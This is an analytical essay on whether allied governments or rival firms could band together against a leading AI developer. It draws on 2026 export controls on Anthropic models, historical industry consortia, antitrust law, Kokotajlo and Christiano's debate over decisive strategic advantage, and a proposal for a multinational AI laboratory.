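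National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model. Like the McMahon Act, it cut off allies along with rivals, but it lasted a much shorter time. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

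The allies first asked for exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* describes British and European lobbying and discussions between American and EU officials about a "trusted partner" scheme. At a G7 lunch on 17 June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports no binding result.

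### Did allies hedge?

European politicians reacted with alarm. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) urged European governments to control their digital dependencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagreed about how to do this. Gitta Kutyniok, of LMU Munich, wanted a joint European effort like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Europe could not build models as good as Fable 5. He recommended contracts that guarantee access, tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

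The directive cannot have caused all of the hedging that people now associate with it, because some of it came earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Could it be a response to the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Canada's Cohere announces a deal to buy the German AI company Aleph Alpha | No |
| 3 June | European Commission proposes a technology package worth 422 billion euros | No |
| Late June | EU and several European governments join Pax Silica | Possibly, but it ties them closer to Washington |
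| September | Canada and Germany promise money for LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal | Possibly |
| 29 October | Canada announces a C$1.6 billion stake in Cohere | Possibly |

The European package shows that governments were already worried about American technology. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) attributes that worry partly to Trump's tariffs and his demands for Greenland. The Commission had not settled how to finance the ten-year package. Even if fully funded, it would provide about $49 billion a year for chips, data centres and software combined, or about 6 percent of what Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026.

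Canada's stake in Cohere is the clearest hedge since the June order. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada would not wait for people it did not know or trust to decide the future of AI. In return for the investment, Cohere promised to keep its headquarters in Canada. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) cites the June order as an example of the dependence such investments are meant to reduce, but Canada had other quarrels with Washington and might have invested anyway. The American chip designer Nvidia also took part in the funding round, which raised C$7 billion in total, less than 1 percent of what the five American cloud companies planned to invest that year.

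Canada and Germany will together give LawZero up to about C$300 million, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). LawZero, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is trying to develop AI that predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. The money will also pay for computers, but LawZero's main aim is safety, so only part of this spending is a hedge against an American cutoff.

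The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, in the same month that Washington cut European users off from Fable 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) says the Commerce Department can still withdraw access to AI models whenever it chooses. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations at Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere profits from that conclusion, but what Canada and the EU have done since is consistent with it.

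None of these steps withheld anything from the United States. Governments mainly funded alternatives, which might make them less vulnerable to American retaliation in later years. Companies were less willing to change. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European businesses opposed pressure to buy local technology even after the cutoff, because they expected it to be less efficient.

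## Can firms band together against a leading firm?

Firms have helped to weaken a leading rival by agreeing on a common standard and by pooling research, but there is no clear case in which they ended a rival's technology lead by jointly refusing to deal with it. One reason is that firms risk breaking competition law if they form such a coalition without a government's order, while governments can form one whenever they like.

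### Refusing together

In American law, a group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. In the leading case, Klor's, a small appliance retailer in San Francisco, complained that the department store chain next door, Broadway-Hale, had used its buying power to turn suppliers against it. According to the complaint before the U.S. Supreme Court, General Electric, RCA, Zenith and others had agreed to sell to Klor's on much worse terms or not at all.

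In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), the defendants did not deny the boycott but argued that the public had lost nothing, because hundreds of other shops sold appliances. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence. It held that the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids a group boycott even if the victim is too small for its disappearance to affect the market. The court narrowed the rule in a 1985 case about office supplies. A joint refusal to deal is now most likely to be illegal if the firms have market power or control something the target needs to compete.

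This leaves firms little room to boycott a technology leader. They could take away its advantage only by cutting off something it needs, and courts are most likely to condemn boycotts that do this.

Judges treat a firm that acts alone much more leniently than firms that act together. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, any company may refuse on its own to do business with another. When one supplier refuses, others can still compete for the customer, but an agreement among them removes that competition. The main exception is for monopolists. The FTC's *Competition Counts* gives the example of a small town's only newspaper, which could not turn away advertisers for also using a local television station.

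Several suppliers could therefore legally stop selling to a leader if each decided independently. But they could not legally promise each other to do so, and without such a promise, suspicion among them can be enough to break an embargo, as in the earlier example with five suppliers. Firms can lobby together for a government ban, and American courts generally protect such lobbying. They can also obey a ban once it exists, as chipmakers do with the controls on China.

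### Nine PC makers against IBM

IBM set the standard for personal computers in 1981 with a design that other firms could copy. Makers of "clones" took much of the market, and in April 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new range of computers, the PS/2. Most of them used a new bus, the Micro Channel. A bus connects expansion cards, such as those for networks or disks, to the rest of the computer. The Micro Channel was faster than the old bus, but old cards did not fit it. IBM also wanted royalties of up to 5 percent of a clone's price, and payment for the use of its patents in machines that clone makers had already sold.

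In September 1988 nine manufacturers announced a rival bus, the Extended Industry Standard Architecture (EISA). They were AST, Compaq, Epson, Hewlett-Packard, NEC, Olivetti, Tandy, Wyse and Zenith. EISA moved 32 bits of data at a time, like the fastest version of the Micro Channel, but it also accepted the old cards. Intel made chips for it. The first EISA computers went on sale about a year after the announcement.

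The nine firms refused only to adopt IBM's design, and IBM could still buy every part it needed. Such a coalition is easier to hold together than an embargo, because a firm that abandons a common standard loses access to everything its partners have made to fit it, while a supplier that breaks an embargo gains the customers its partners have refused.

EISA was only part of the reason IBM failed to regain control of the PC. The new bus was expensive and sold mainly in servers, while most buyers stayed with the old one. IBM had also begun to lose its technical lead before 1988. Compaq released a PC with Intel's 386 processor in 1986, months before IBM did. EISA may have helped mainly by reassuring buyers that they could keep using their old cards. In the mid-1990s, PCI, an Intel bus that IBM also adopted, replaced both new designs. Compaq passed IBM as the largest PC maker in 1994, but by then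 Intel and Microsoft had most of the control over the PC's design.

### Open links against Nvidia

Nvidia's strength in AI comes partly from NVLink, which joins its chips so closely that a rack of 72 can work almost like one processor. Nvidia originally kept NVLink for systems built around its own chips. In May 2024 AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced a group to develop an open alternative, later named UALink. The group published its first specification, for connecting up to 1,024 AI chips, in April 2025. An older group, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, works on the networks between racks, where Nvidia sells InfiniBand.

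These firms still do business with Nvidia. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its largest customers, and Nvidia itself has joined the Ultra Ethernet Consortium.

Nvidia has an important advantage that IBM lacked against the nine firms behind EISA. IBM had abandoned a bus that millions of people used, so the nine could offer continuity. Nvidia has kept its customers' software working from one generation of chips to the next, so its challengers must ask customers to switch.

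Nvidia also responded more flexibly than IBM. In May 2025 it announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors to Nvidia's links as long as the system includes some Nvidia technology. Intel agreed that September to design processors with NVLink, and Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel. Amazon, another member of the UALink group, said in December that one of its future AI chips would support NVLink. Broadcom had already switched to promoting its own Ethernet-based approach. A leader can thus split a standards coalition by licensing its technology on better terms. The members still gain something, because the leader offers those terms only while the threat of an alternative is believable.

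Nvidia showed no sign of damage by the end of 2025. Its networking revenue was $8.2 billion in the three months to that October, 162 percent more than a year earlier. It is too early to judge UALink itself, since AMD planned its first large systems based on the standard for 2026.

### SEMATECH

Japanese chipmakers caught up with American ones partly by pooling research. Between 1976 and 1980 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba took part in a joint programme on chip technology, and the Japanese government paid about 40 percent of the cost. By the mid-1980s Japan led in memory chips. The American share of world chip sales fell from more than half early in the decade to under 40 percent near its end.

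Fourteen American companies, including IBM, Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola, responded in 1987 by founding SEMATECH, a research consortium for chip manufacturing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half from the Defense Department and half from members, who paid roughly 1 percent of their chip sales. A 1984 law had reduced the legal risk by limiting the damages that registered research ventures could owe under competition law.

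The rival chipmakers in SEMATECH were unwilling to share their best manufacturing methods, so it shifted most of its effort to the American firms that supplied all of them with machines and materials. This was easier to agree on because a better machine helped every member without revealing anyone's secrets.

SEMATECH excluded foreign firms, and its early contracts gave members first claim on some of the machines it paid to develop. These restrictions did little harm to Japanese chipmakers, which could buy from Nikon, Canon and other suppliers at home. The complaints came from smaller American chipmakers outside the consortium, such as Cypress Semiconductor.

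In a 1996 paper, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied how the consortium affected its members' research spending. Spending should have risen relative to that of other American chipmakers if the subsidy led members to do research they would otherwise have skipped, and fallen if membership mainly let them avoid repeating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow estimated that it fell by about 9 percent, or $300 million a year. This suggests that members duplicated less research, and they may have achieved as much as before or more despite spending less. It also suggests that they would have paid for the consortium themselves, as they did after federal funding ended in 1996.

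American firms regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. SEMATECH's supporters gave it much of the credit, pointing to better American machines and closer cooperation between chipmakers and their suppliers. But the decline had stopped by about 1990, which was probably too soon for joint research begun in 1988 to have changed many factories. Several other causes could explain the recovery:

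- Intel had left the memory business in 1985 to concentrate on processors, and demand for these grew with the PC.
- South Korean firms took memory sales from the Japanese, and Samsung became the largest maker of the main type of memory chip around 1992.
- The yen rose sharply after 1985, and Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s.
- A 1986 trade agreement set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and pressed Japan to buy more foreign ones.

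SEMATECH's biggest failure was in lithography. It spent heavily to save GCA, an American maker of lithography machines, but chipmakers, including its own members, had come to rely on Nikon's machines and bought few from GCA, which closed in 1993. ASML, a Dutch company, eventually took the lead in lithography from the Japanese firms.

Members also lost interest in pooling when they no longer felt threatened. In 1989 seven American companies announced U.S. Memories, a joint venture to make memory chips. Computer makers were short of memory chips at the time and afraid of depending on Japan. The shortage eased within months, most computer makers declined to invest, and the venture collapsed in January 1990.

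### Refusals by AI companies

The best-known refusals in AI have come from leading developers acting alone to hold others back. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned by companies from places where Anthropic does not sell. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that Chinese firms were still getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. One of its reasons for the ban was that these customers could use its Claude models for distillation. The ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

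The targets had other suppliers. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bans Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the absence of American products from China spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Napoleon's blockade sheltered French cotton spinners from competition in the same way, although Chinese companies would presumably have built models anyway.

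The ban also did not end unauthorised access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

American developers have also cut off customers that joined a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. OpenAI's deal fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access within weeks.

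OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a more widely used coding tool, went much the same way. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November and would not provide new ones, including Astra, in the meantime. Its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. But OpenAI also sells a competing tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the decision as using model access against a competitor.

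Cursor could manage without OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes its chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic. He had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor also offered models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, and its users could still use OpenAI's models through their own accounts.

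Cursor also had a Chinese alternative. It had built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. No American company could have cut off a model that Cursor had already downloaded. But Cursor later told Congress that it might phase out Chinese models.

The cutoff never took full effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement also gave Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, access to Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. The threat may therefore have worked as a sanction against conduct, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms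 (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*), so SpaceX may simply have paid more.

### Joint measures against distillation

American AI companies have cooperated most closely on detecting distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share evidence of distillation attempts that break their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). There is no report that they have agreed on which customers to refuse, so this is a coalition for sharing information, which helps each member withhold its technology more effectively.

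American AI companies have a lot to gain from working together against distillation if it halves the American lead over China, as the Institute for Progress estimates. But a developer that wants to copy an American model needs only one good source, so the company with the weakest checks can undo much of the others' work. A developer can also copy a model without any contact with the American companies, by buying other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that this is much harder to prevent than direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop. The American companies were still warning the authorities about distillation that September, five months after Bloomberg reported that they were cooperating.

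The legal position depends on what the firms share. In 2014 American competition authorities said that exchanging technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI companies, but says it probably does not cover agreements on output or on when to release models. A list of suspicious access patterns resembles the information the 2014 statement covers, while a joint blacklist of customers would be much closer to the agreement against Klor's.

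The companies want more certainty and have asked Congress to protect them from competition law when they cooperate against theft and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The think tank would grant this protection only to companies that regularly release open-weight models. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is sceptical of such exemptions. He said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies could use the two together to keep competitors out.

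### Why building has worked better

Japan's memory makers are the clearest case of pooled research helping followers overtake a leader, although they also invested heavily on their own. EISA and SEMATECH probably contributed less to the declines of the leaders they challenged, which also had other causes. None of these coalitions relied on denying the leader anything important.

The lack of evidence on joint refusals does not prove that they would fail. Companies rarely try them openly, partly because they are illegal, and a refusal that stayed secret would leave no record. Huawei's loss of its phone business shows how much damage suppliers can do when they all stop selling to a firm, but Huawei's suppliers stopped only because governments ordered them to.

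A company that has helped to develop a better machine can keep using it after its partners leave, whereas a supplier that gives up sales to a leader gets nothing in return if another supplier steps in.

No group of AI companies has yet pooled research on the scale of SEMATECH to catch up with the leading developers. Companies can get some of the same benefit from open-weight models without any agreement. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, and Cursor could build on it without joining a consortium or sharing anything in return.

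## Does reliance on a few people working face to face make AI coalitions harder to sustain?

If AI progress depends on a few people who talk in person, rival developers will find it hard to pool their research. But a coalition that only refuses to sell chips avoids this problem because its members don't need to share research. The argument comes from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), which asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if progress were gradual and involved many groups.

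One objection is that the other groups would unite against the leading project and keep their technology from it. Kokotajlo replied that coalitions to share AI research would be harder to build than trade embargoes, because he thought AI progress came much more from "rare smart individuals talking face-to-face", whereas an economy depends on millions of people. He gave no evidence for this and was not very confident in his argument as a whole. His reply also addressed a slightly different question, because it was about sharing research among the followers, while the objection was mainly about keeping technology from the leader.

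### A leader and nine rivals

In Kokotajlo's model, each project publishes or hides its innovations, and it can use its own plus any that others publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader makes 10 innovations a year and hides them all, while nine rivals make 8 each and publish half. The rivals publish 36 in total, so the leader can use 46. Each rival can use 40, which are those 36 plus the 4 it hid. The leader stays ahead even though its rivals together make about seven times as many innovations.

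| What the nine rivals do | Innovations the leader can use | Innovations each rival can use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish half | 46 | 40 |
| Publish nothing and share nothing | 10 | 8 |
| Publish everything | 82 | 72 |
| Pool everything and shut the leader out | 10 | 72 |
| Pool everything, but all of it leaks to the leader | 82 | 72 |
| Two pool in secret while seven publish half | 38 | 44 for the two, 32 for the seven |

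The rivals overtake the leader only if they share with each other and keep the results secret, but not all of them have to take part. Two rivals that pool their work in secret can use 44 innovations, while the leader can use 38, and a coalition of two is much easier to hold together than one of nine.

The leader would need to obtain 62 of the 72 pooled innovations, or 86 percent, to match the coalition. The coalition could stay ahead despite a few leaks, but not if a member handed over everything. This would also be harder to repair than a breach of a chip embargo, because a government can stop a supplier's later shipments of chips, but the leader would keep any discoveries it had received.

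These figures assume that no two projects discover the same thing, but AI developers work on similar problems. If all nine rivals found the same eight innovations, their pool would contain only eight, and the leader would stay ahead.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose views Kokotajlo had been disputing, rejected the premise that AI progress depends on rare individuals. He thought compute, energy, data and other software drove most of it. He expected the insights of a few people to matter even less as AI became a larger part of the economy.

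Christiano also thought Kokotajlo's model left out trade. Most companies pay to use other companies' private technology. If the nine rivals license their hidden innovations to each other, each can use 72, as in the secret pool, without giving anything away. A leader that refuses to trade has only its own 10 and the 36 published ones. Even if every innovation were public, the leader would still need chips, power and buildings from the rest of the economy. A project that sold its technology could buy more of these than one that kept it to itself.

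Kokotajlo answered that a leader could buy what it needed with investors' money, at least for a few years. At the time, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit. He also thought a large coalition would leak more than a single company, because it would include many people who might sell its secrets. To prevent leaks, its members would have to put a few people in charge of everything. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength rather than one uniting everybody against the leader.

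The leading American developers have since done some of what each of them described. They sell access to their AI systems, which brings in money as Christiano expected, but keep many of their methods secret. This works less well than either strategy alone would in the model, because customers can copy some of a system's ability through distillation.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that in his wider argument he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world.)

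When the rivals publish half their work, each is six innovations behind the leader after a year. A rival that gains access to 40 innovations a year needs about eight weeks to gain six. If everyone becomes ten times as fast, gaining six takes less than a week, and the leader must be 60 innovations ahead to keep its eight-week lead.

Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public discoveries help both projects, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. A project that produces only a small part of the world's progress therefore tends to lose its lead, measured in time, when progress speeds up.

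This makes a coalition against the leader less necessary, because part of the lead may disappear without one, but it doesn't affect whether such a coalition would be hard to form. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a rapid speedup could probably get far enough ahead to take over. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, so they disagreed mostly about companies.

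### How much does meeting in person matter?

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, measured how knowledge moves between firms in Silicon Valley. They used smartphone locations from 2016 and 2017 to follow about 51,500 people who worked at firms with patents or patent applications. They counted a meeting whenever two people from different firms were in the same place at the same time. They then checked whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more.

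People arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so simply comparing firms whose workers meet often with firms whose workers rarely meet would exaggerate the effect of meetings. For each pair of firms they studied, Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at how often workers at the firms next door, in unrelated industries, crossed paths. If those workers often did, the likely reason was the layout of roads, housing and cafés, which would also bring together workers at the two firms under study, whether or not they had anything to learn from each other.

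On this basis, removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings would reduce patent citations between firms by about 8 percent. If a quarter of office workers worked from home, citations would fall by about 5 percent. Personal contact matters, but most of the knowledge flow that citations measure would continue after a large cut in meetings. The effect may be smaller outside Silicon Valley, where people are known for meeting often. Citations are also a rough measure, since a firm can learn something valuable that it never patents.

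Chance meetings could also hurt a coalition. Atkin and colleagues studied how knowledge moves between separate firms, and a coalition that pools its knowledge in secret has to keep it from reaching the leader in this way. A coalition laboratory with an office in San Francisco would learn more from its neighbours at American developers, but they would learn from it too.

Distance also affects people who have already agreed to work together. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the older work it built on. Of the papers by teams in a single city, 28 percent were disruptive, compared with 22 percent of those by teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

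Most of this difference came from other factors, such as field and team size. After allowing for these and comparing the same authors, Lin and colleagues found a drop of only about 3 to 4 percent for papers and patents. Remote teams' work even received more citations on average. But the same scientist helped to conceive the research in 63 percent of on-site projects and 51 percent of remote ones. Remote collaborators were more likely to do technical work on somebody else's idea.

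If distance cut the output of all nine rivals by 4 percent, their pool would fall from 72 innovations to 69. Even a drop as steep as the one from 28 to 22 percent would leave them with 57, far more than the leader's 10. The most disruptive AI ideas may depend on personal contact more than the average paper does. The studies also provide little evidence about rivals who don't want to cooperate, because remote co-authors have already chosen to share their work. For a coalition of competing companies, persuading researchers to share at all is probably a bigger problem than the distance between them.

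### Ideas or compute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much developers' own methods contribute to model performance. They compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They also estimated how much performance improved over time with the same compute, and how much it differed between developers.

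At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best late one was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Improvement is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, adjusted for guessing.

| Source of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
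|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Better methods across the industry | +0.7 |
| Methods specific to the developer | +0.3 |
| Differences between individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The negative figure means GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. A coalition with clever researchers but few chips could therefore build good, cheap models more easily than take the lead.

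This supports Christiano, but not as strongly as the percentages suggest. Investors give more money to developers with respected researchers, so some of the apparent effect of compute may be due to talent. Mertens and colleagues also had to use outside estimates of compute for several secretive developers, and they left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which have been central to progress since 2025.

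New ideas can also depend on compute for their value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements to try to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes helped only slightly, and together they made the models less than ten times more efficient.

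The big exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In small experiments, it needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2017 gave a reduction of about 77 times. Together, the transformer and a later change in how developers balanced model size against training data made up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their largest experimental models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the estimates for large models depend heavily on extrapolation.

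The transformer also supports Kokotajlo's argument, because eight researchers, most of them at Google, invented it. But they published it in 2017, so their rivals needed no coalition to get it, and the idea was then most useful to whoever had the most chips. If an idea leaked from a coalition's research pool, the United States could likewise gain more from it than the followers who discovered it, because it has most of the world's AI compute.

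### Where the researchers are

Top AI researchers are more spread out than Kokotajlo's phrase "rare smart individuals" might suggest. Chinese organisations already employ slightly more of them than American organisations do. If the trend of the past ten years continued, China would have twice as many as the United States by 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

This is mainly because China now keeps more of its graduates. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 percent of researchers with a first degree from China were still there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. Those who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. American AI would suffer if they left, since 38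 percent of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

Other countries could also draw on a large pool of researchers, but they would have to persuade some of them to come home. The article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people such as a Canadian who works in California.

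Hiring is one of the main ways secrets move between AI companies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", because researchers take their former employers' methods with them. Samuel Slater brought British cotton-spinning methods to America in the same way. A follower can catch up partly by hiring from the leader, but the leader can also hire from a coalition, often with more money to offer. A coalition that depends on 150 people has fewer people to watch than a whole industry does, but losing any one of them would do it more harm.

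Governments have also made it harder for researchers to meet. Some Chinese researchers could not get visas when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took place in Canada (Jiang, *NeurIPS, the ‘AI Olympics’, gets new hurdles in Canada*). Joint AI research between the United States and China peaked in 2019, according to a study of 1.4 million publications described in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Lingfei Wu, who worked on the study of remote teams, told *Physics Magazine* that countries need more open immigration policies so that young scientists can meet regularly (Wright).

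Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite this separation, which is some evidence that AI progress doesn't require personal contact across borders. But China has a large AI community whose members can meet easily, and its developers can also learn from published papers and by distillation. A smaller country that lost contact with both China and the United States might do much worse.

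### What if AI systems do the research?

Leicht expects most workers at a leading AI developer in 2027 to be AI agents, programs that do tasks such as writing code and running experiments. People would mostly come up with ideas and talk to each other. Personal contact would then matter more for the few people still directing the research, but most of the work would no longer depend on it.

A coalition could share AI research agents more easily than researchers, because a company can copy a model to data centres in ten countries without arranging visas or persuading anyone to move. Copying also makes theft more damaging, since a spy who copied the files of a laboratory's best model could take much of its research workforce at once, while a departing researcher remembers only some of its methods.

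The followers would first need good agents, and the best ones are American. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. He also expects hiring from American laboratories to become less useful, because companies are dividing their work among separate teams and AI agents reduce the need for people to share information. A coalition that waited several years might find few researchers who knew enough to help it catch up.

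Automated research would still need compute to turn better methods into better models. A common way to estimate progress in methods assumes that

C = A · T

where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. On this assumption, better methods can make up for any shortage of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better methods help only while T is larger than A, so capability can never exceed T². If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 20 has no effect until the developer gets more compute.

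Developers would then need chips both to run the automated researchers and to use the methods they discover. However, the evidence that better methods need more compute comes from a period in which developers kept getting more of it. They may have found methods that suit large computers because those were the computers they had. Researchers short of chips, whether human or automated, might find different methods.

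### Joint laboratories

A joint laboratory avoids some of the difficulties of a research pool. Its researchers have the same employer, so they have no reason to hide their work from each other, and they can meet every day. The governments only have to agree on who pays and who can use the results. A joint laboratory also fits Kokotajlo's remark that a successful coalition is just another project.

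The most detailed proposal is Leicht's, written in June 2026, just after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5. Under his plan, a group of democracies would spend roughly $500 billion over four years to build an AI model as good as the best American ones.

| Item | Leicht's rough cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | 25 |
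| Staff | 65 |
| Payments to households, industries and regions to limit opposition | 80 |
| Existing AI companies | 25 |
| Power supply and electricity grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Compute is a little over 60 percent of the total and staff about 13 percent. Leicht admits that his numbers could be off by a lot, and some are inconsistent. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5–8 million a year each, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Even so, staff would have to cost almost five times his estimate to match compute.

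A few people would still be essential to the project. Leicht budgets about $2.5 billion for seven founders, or around $360 million each, because other researchers would join only if they trusted the founders' judgement. He would spread the laboratory across several cities, partly because its members would argue about where to put it. Judging by Lin and colleagues' results, the laboratory might lose some good ideas by being spread out, but probably not many.

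Leicht is more worried about members leaving. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The United States could offer any member new data centres or better access to American technology in return for leaving. To discourage members from accepting, he wants them to commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably and to lose their investment if they leave early. The threat of such a loss kept a supplier loyal in the earlier example with five suppliers. It would not keep researchers from leaving, which is one reason he would pay them so much.

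The laboratory would also need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and Washington could stop the sale. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips from the United States. The joint laboratory would therefore depend on a coalition to withhold supplies from the leader, and would face all the problems of such a coalition. Without Japan and South Korea, the members would lack two of the strongest threats. The Netherlands would have to rely on ASML, whose machines need American parts. Nvidia might lobby for the sale, as Leicht hopes, because it wants many customers and depends on some of the inputs the coalition could cut off.

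The article on the OECD's site is more optimistic about what countries could do with the compute they already plan to have. It proposes that they share the cost of training a model, which doesn't depend on how many people use it, and then run their own copies. By 2027, the EU plans to have five large data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would have roughly a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan.

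The article cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which built strong models relatively cheaply, as evidence that scale is not everything. But Mertens and colleagues found that efficient methods helped most below the frontier. A laboratory with half a million chips might provide a useful model for governments that do not want to depend on American ones, but would be unlikely to overtake the leader. Leicht thinks a model a few months behind would be of little use if, as he fears, the US government keeps the best AI to itself and followers cannot even study it.

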